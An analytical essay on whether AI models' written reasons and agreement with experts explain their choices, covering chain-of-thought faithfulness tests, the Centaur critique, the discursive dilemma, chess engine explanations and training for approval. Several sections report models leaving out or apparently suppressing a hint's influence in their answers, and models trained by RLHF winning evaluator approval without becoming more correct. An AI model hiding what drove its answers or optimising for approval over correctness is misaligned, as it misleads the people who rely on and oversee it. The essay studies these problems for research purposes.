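Language models can write out reasons for their answers, so researchers can test how often those reasons leave out something that influenced the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, with added hints that pointed to a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Earlier tests by other researchers had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. These figures are rough, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points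 apart.

A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in the reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in the final answers only 28.6% of the time. Young thinks the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. The final answers may also be too short to mention everything. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

A second test removes one step of the written reasoning to see whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that in general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of steps changed the answer when removed. In OpenAI's o4-mini, a model trained to reason, the figure was 74 to 88% on five of six tasks. A low figure does not prove that the steps had no effect on the answer, because when two steps each support it independently, removing either one changes nothing.

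Reasoning can also be correct at every step without having produced the answer. Suppose a model has to double 7 and add 1, and it writes 14, then 15. It may have used the 14 to get 15, or it may have gone straight from 7 to 15. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) explains that checking whether the steps agree cannot distinguish these cases. The researcher has to change the middle step. If the 14 is changed to 20, a model that uses the step will answer 21, while a model that ignores it will still answer 15.

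More accurate models do not necessarily give more faithful reasons. *RFEval* (2026) compares accuracy with how much the stated reasoning determined the answer, across many models and tasks, and finds a correlation of only 0.09, which could easily be chance. Readers may also fail to notice unfaithful reasons. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two studies in which people often found a model's explanation persuasive even when its answer was wrong.

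An explanation is simpler than the process it describes, so the two will always differ in some cases. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore suggest asking how faithful an explanation is for a particular task and kind of case, and whether that is enough for its purpose, rather than demanding perfect faithfulness. A reason that holds in 90% of kidney cases might be good enough for training junior doctors but not for deciding whether to let the model prescribe alone.

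### Identical choices from different procedures

In this simplified example, experts give antibiotics when a patient's white-cell count is above 12. Program A uses the same rule. Program B gives antibiotics when the patient's temperature is above 38°C, regardless of the count.

| Patient | Temperature | White-cell count | Experts | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.1 | 16 | Treat | Treat | Treat |
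| 2 | 38.6 | 14 | Treat | Treat | Treat |
| 3 | 36.9 | 7 | Don't treat | Don't treat | Don't treat |
| 4 | 37.2 | 9 | Don't treat | Don't treat | Don't treat |
| 5 | 38.8 | 8 | Don't treat | Don't treat | Treat |

If the test stops at patient 4, both programs agree with the experts on every patient, so any score based on their choices is the same for both. The explanation "It treats patients with high white-cell counts" fits both programs' choices equally well, but it is faithful only to program A.

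Testing more patients helps, but slowly. If temperature and white-cell count point in different directions in 1% of patients, a test on 100 patients has a 37% chance of including none of them. With 300 patients, the chance is still 5%. Even a much larger test at the same hospital may not be enough if the model is later used at a hospital where many patients take drugs that suppress fever.

An enormous number of rules can fit the same set of choices. With ten yes-or-no findings, there are 1,024 possible kinds of patient. A test that covers 1,000 of them leaves 24 untested, and there are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, ways to decide which of those to treat. Each gives a different rule with a perfect score on the test. Most of these rules are absurd, and a researcher can reasonably favour simple ones, but program B's rule is as simple as program A's.

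Testing the program on all 1,024 kinds of patient would show what it chooses, but not how it chooses. Two programs could make the same choices even if one applied the experts' rule and the other looked up each answer in a stored list. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many methods for evaluating explanations assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They present this as an assumption, not an established fact, and the stored list is a counterexample to it.

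#### Centaur

Psychology offers a much larger example. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* introduced Centaur, a language model trained on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people it had not been trained on, generally better than models psychologists had built for particular tasks. It is in effect a human predictor for the whole of experimental psychology. If accurate prediction were enough to explain choices, Centaur should explain a great deal.

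*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports that Centaur still outperformed the specialised models when researchers removed the description of the task. Much of its advantage came from patterns in each person's earlier choices. If somebody has pressed the left button five times in a row, a program can often guess the next press without knowing what the buttons do. When the researchers removed the earlier choices instead, Centaur did worse than the specialised models on some tasks.

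This is good evidence that Centaur can predict people's choices without representing the problem they are trying to solve, but not that it always does so. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* quotes a researcher who points out that the critics tested only four tasks and that Centaur still performed best with the full context. Centaur had also predicted choices in situations new to it, which the critics did not address.

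Other critics looked at behaviour besides Centaur's choices. O'Grady (2025) reports complaints that Centaur can recall far more digits than people can and has superhuman reaction times. A person with such a memory would solve many of the tasks differently. *Not Even Wrong* (2025), a comment by several researchers, argues that Centaur leads towards a single model of behaviour with no cognition in it.

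The same doubt applies to the expert predictors in a ranking. Maia-3, for example, predicts chess moves better when it has the previous positions. A doctor's last ten prescriptions would also help predict the next one, whatever is wrong with the patient. Using past choices is acceptable in a predictor, but it means that even a very accurate human probability may contain little information about why experts choose as they do.

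### A combined judgement with no reasoning behind it

So far the experts have had one reason in common. Suppose instead that three doctors all agree to give a drug only if P, the infection is bacterial, and Q, the drug is safe for this patient. They judge the case as follows:

| | P: bacterial? | Q: safe? | Treat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Doctor 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Doctor 3 | No | Yes | No |
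| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each doctor is consistent, yet most think the infection is bacterial, most think the drug is safe, and most refuse to give it. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. It first came up in law, when three judges had to decide whether there was a valid contract and whether the defendant had broken it.

If a model also refuses treatment, its choice has a human probability of two-thirds. But the experts have no common reason for refusing that the model could share. Doctors 2 and 3 refuse for different reasons, and each rejects the other's. An explanation built from the majority view on each question would be "the infection is bacterial and the drug is safe, so don't treat", which no doctor believes.

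Even when experts all make the same choice, they may not share a reason for it. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees vote on whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They will do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the cost is bearable. Each employee doubts a different condition, so all three vote no, although each condition has the support of two of them.

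Asking many experts about P and Q separately doesn't solve the problem. If a fraction *a* of them accepts P and a fraction *b* accepts Q, the fraction who accept both can be anywhere from *a* + *b* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to the smaller of *a* and *b*. When two-thirds accept each, anywhere from one-third to two-thirds would treat, so the separate answers don't determine whether a majority would.

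List and Pettit proved that replacing majority voting with some other rule will not remove the difficulty in general. No procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgements if it accepts every possible combination of consistent individual judgements, counts everyone equally and treats every question in the same way. A group therefore has to give something up:

- It can vote only on P and Q and deduce the rest. The three doctors would then treat the patient, although two of them individually would not.
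- It can require larger majorities. With three questions, accepting only answers with more than two-thirds support prevents contradictions, but in this case the group would decide nothing.
- It can hope that its members differ in an orderly way. Suppose an odd number of doctors can stand in a line so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side of those who say no. The majority's answers are then exactly those of the doctor in the middle, so at least one person has reasoned that way.

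The theorem applies to yes-or-no judgements, but an expert reference usually contains probabilities. A report that 67% of experts accept P, 67% accept Q and 33% would treat is consistent. The problem arises when someone reads those percentages as an account of what the experts were thinking.

It seems better to record each expert's reasons along with their choice and to compare the model with individual experts, because agreement with two-thirds of the panel does not show which doctor's refusal the model's resembles. If the model stops refusing the drug when a researcher changes the test results that bear on safety, but not when the researcher changes the evidence of infection, its refusal resembles doctor 2's.

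### Reasons that experts supply afterwards

Experts can often find a reason for a machine's choice once they have seen it. In The Gradient's *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2022), the machine-learning researcher Derek Metcalf interviews the chess grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who has spent years interpreting the play of AlphaZero, Leela and Stockfish. Metcalf compares this work to reading predictions in tea leaves.

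Sadler's method is more careful than the comparison suggests. He has engines play many games from the same position under different conditions and looks for what the successful games have in common, such as an exchange of queens. He does this because, he finds, engines never produce the key point of a position themselves. DecodeChess, a program that puts Stockfish's analysis into words, gives him one very good insight mixed with about fifty irrelevant ones.

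A lesson found in this way may be true of the position without explaining why the engine chose its move. Sadler says the search is far too deep to explain. In older versions of Stockfish, much of the program's immediate assessment of a position was wrong, and the search corrected it. Suppose Stockfish exchanges queens because, among the millions of positions it examined, those after the exchange scored slightly better. "Exchange queens, because your king will be safer in the endgame" might be excellent advice, but the program may have calculated nothing that corresponds to it. Sadler has more hope of learning from Leela's network, which plays at about the level of an international master without looking ahead.

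Sadler also tells a story about Peter Heine Nielsen, who helped Magnus Carlsen prepare for games when Carlsen was world champion. Nielsen described an idea that his team had found by thinking about what AlphaZero tended to play. Sadler had never seen AlphaZero do anything of the kind, and he was impressed that people could "make a connection where there was none". The idea may well have been good, but it was apparently wrong as a description of AlphaZero.

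An explanation written after a choice is hard to test on that choice, because the expert already knew what the model had chosen. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fairer test, forward simulation, in which people receive a new case and the explanation, then predict what the model will do. Suppose players who have read Sadler's lesson correctly predict 40 of an engine's next 50 moves, and equally strong players who have not read it predict 30. The lesson then contains information about how the engine plays. Without the second group, the score of 40 would be weak evidence, because strong players can predict many good moves anyway.

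Passing this test would still show only that the explanation predicts the engine's choices. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles also became better at finding its moves, but this does not show that they had begun to calculate as AlphaZero does.

### What happens when the ranking becomes a training target

A company that wants doctors to trust its model might train it to score well on the ranking. If the company rewards human probability directly, the model's best strategy is to make the experts' favourite choice every time. In the earlier four-option example, it would always pick A and never D, even though D had the best chance of winning. A reviewer who looked for surprising choices would find none, and any mistakes would be among choices that look normal.

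Researchers build expert predictors by training a model to imitate the full range of expert choices, which avoids this collapse. But high agreement is then mainly evidence that the training worked. Researchers can still use new cases to test whether the model has learned something general, but not whether it came to reason like an expert on its own, because the developers selected it for looking like one.

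#### An experiment with false clues

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested the effect of training a model to give human-looking reasons. They trained networks to recognise items of clothing pasted onto photographs, and planted a false clue in the training pictures, such as a coloured square in the corner that usually matched the type of clothing. The ordinary networks learned to use the clue, and the stronger its link to the clothing during training, the worse they did on test pictures where the clue was random.

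The researchers then used outlines of the clothing as the human reason, meaning the part of the picture that ought to matter. They tried two kinds of training:

1. Some networks had to produce better explanations. An explanation here is a map of which parts of the picture most affect the network's answer, and the training rewarded maps that kept to the clothing.
2. Other networks trained on altered pictures, for example with everything except the clothing removed.

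Training on the explanations made the maps look much more sensible. The average share of importance that fell on the clothing rose by up to 14 percentage points, but accuracy on pictures with random clues rose by at most 1.6 points. Training on altered pictures raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points, and the networks relied more on the clothing. Neither kind of training reliably made the maps more faithful.

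Someone who judged these networks by their maps would have overestimated how much the first kind of training had changed them. The experiment used small pictures and artificial clues, so its numbers will not apply to doctors or chess players. Even so, training the networks to agree with human reasons clearly improved that agreement much more than it improved the behaviour the agreement was supposed to indicate.

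#### Training for approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models learn to win approval without being right. The researchers used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which teaches a model to produce answers that people, or a predictor of people's ratings, will score highly. Evaluators had three minutes to check an answer about a long story or ten minutes to check a program. After the models were trained, evaluators approved 9.4 percentage points more of the answers in one version of the story task and 14.3 points more of the programs, but correctness barely improved. Evaluators' error rate on the programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

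The study has serious flaws. The ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports that the training code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the questions became impossible to answer, and that the reward model did not receive the story. The critics repeated one version of the experiment with a newer model and the full stories, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they used the newer model with shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of a rising score and falling accuracy did not return. They did not repeat the human evaluation.

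The original result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training. The critics still consider the general risk plausible, and the comparison suggests it should be greatest when neither the model nor its scorer has the facts, because training can then reward only answers that sound right. When both have the facts, the model can do well by being right. Expert raters who have no time to check a long proof are closer to lacking the facts than to having them.

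#### Preferred answers and typical answers

Training on expert preferences can also move a model away from what experts would do. Suppose people write a short answer 60% of the time and a thorough one 40% of the time, but prefer the thorough one by 2 to 1 when they compare them. The usual training target multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with how much people prefer it, much as piKL does with value. If that factor is 2 for the thorough answer and 1 for the short one, a model that began by writing exactly as people do would end up with

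0.4 × 2 / (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1) = 57%

thorough answers, compared with people's 40%. A model that began at 25% would land on 40%, but only because its starting error happened to match the preference.

*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) makes this argument in general and reports that training on preferences can make a model less human-like even when people wrote all the answers and made all the comparisons. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) finds that, on a large collection of psychology experiments, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant consistently reduced its match with human behaviour, across model families and sizes. A developer who trains on expert ratings should therefore not expect the model's choices to also become ones that people are more likely to make.

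### Using the ranking without explaining anything

The best defence of the ranking is that it can be useful without explaining the model's choices. It predicts which choices will surprise experts, and those choices are more often wrong, so a supervisor with limited time can use it to decide which ones to review.

Suppose a model makes 10,000 decisions, 200 of them seriously wrong, and experts have time to review 500. A random selection would contain about 10 of the errors. If 12% of the 500 choices with the lowest human probability are seriously wrong, reviewing those would find 60, six times as many, without anyone needing to know how the model reasons.

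Jacovi and Goldberg accept that an unfaithful explanation can be useful. They imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. The highlighting has nothing to do with how the program reached its answer, but users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions.

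This defence is convincing, but it depends on facts that a hospital or company has to check. In the example, 140 errors remain among the 9,500 choices that nobody reviewed, and these will include the mistakes that experts share. Spending 100 of the 500 reviews on a random sample of the other choices would show, over several months, whether errors are concentrated at the bottom of the ranking. The developers should also not train the model on the ranking that reviewers use, because the errors may then move up the list to choices that nobody reviews.

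### What stronger claims would need

The ranking can support the statement that experts would probably have made a particular choice, provided that its probabilities are accurate. Anyone who wants to say more needs other evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model errs as experts do | Error consistency close to that between experts, on cases of similar difficulty |
| A particular finding led to this choice | The choice changes when only that finding changes, and not after irrelevant changes |
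| The model used a particular concept | Causal interventions on that concept inside the model, for the choice in question |
| The model's written reasons are faithful | Changing a written step changes the answer as the reasoning implies |
| An expert's later explanation is correct | It predicts new choices better than experts can without it, and interventions support the mechanism it describes |
| The model reasons as experts do | Several of these tests, over many kinds of case, with competing explanations ruled out |

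The last claim is the hardest to support, because even if a model passes every test, a different model may pass them too. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) recommends comparing a model with simpler ones and with altered versions of itself. In the antibiotics example, the researcher would compare program A with one that uses only temperature and look for patients on whom they differ. If the temperature-only program matches the experts just as well, the experts' agreement with program A is no evidence that A uses the white-cell count.
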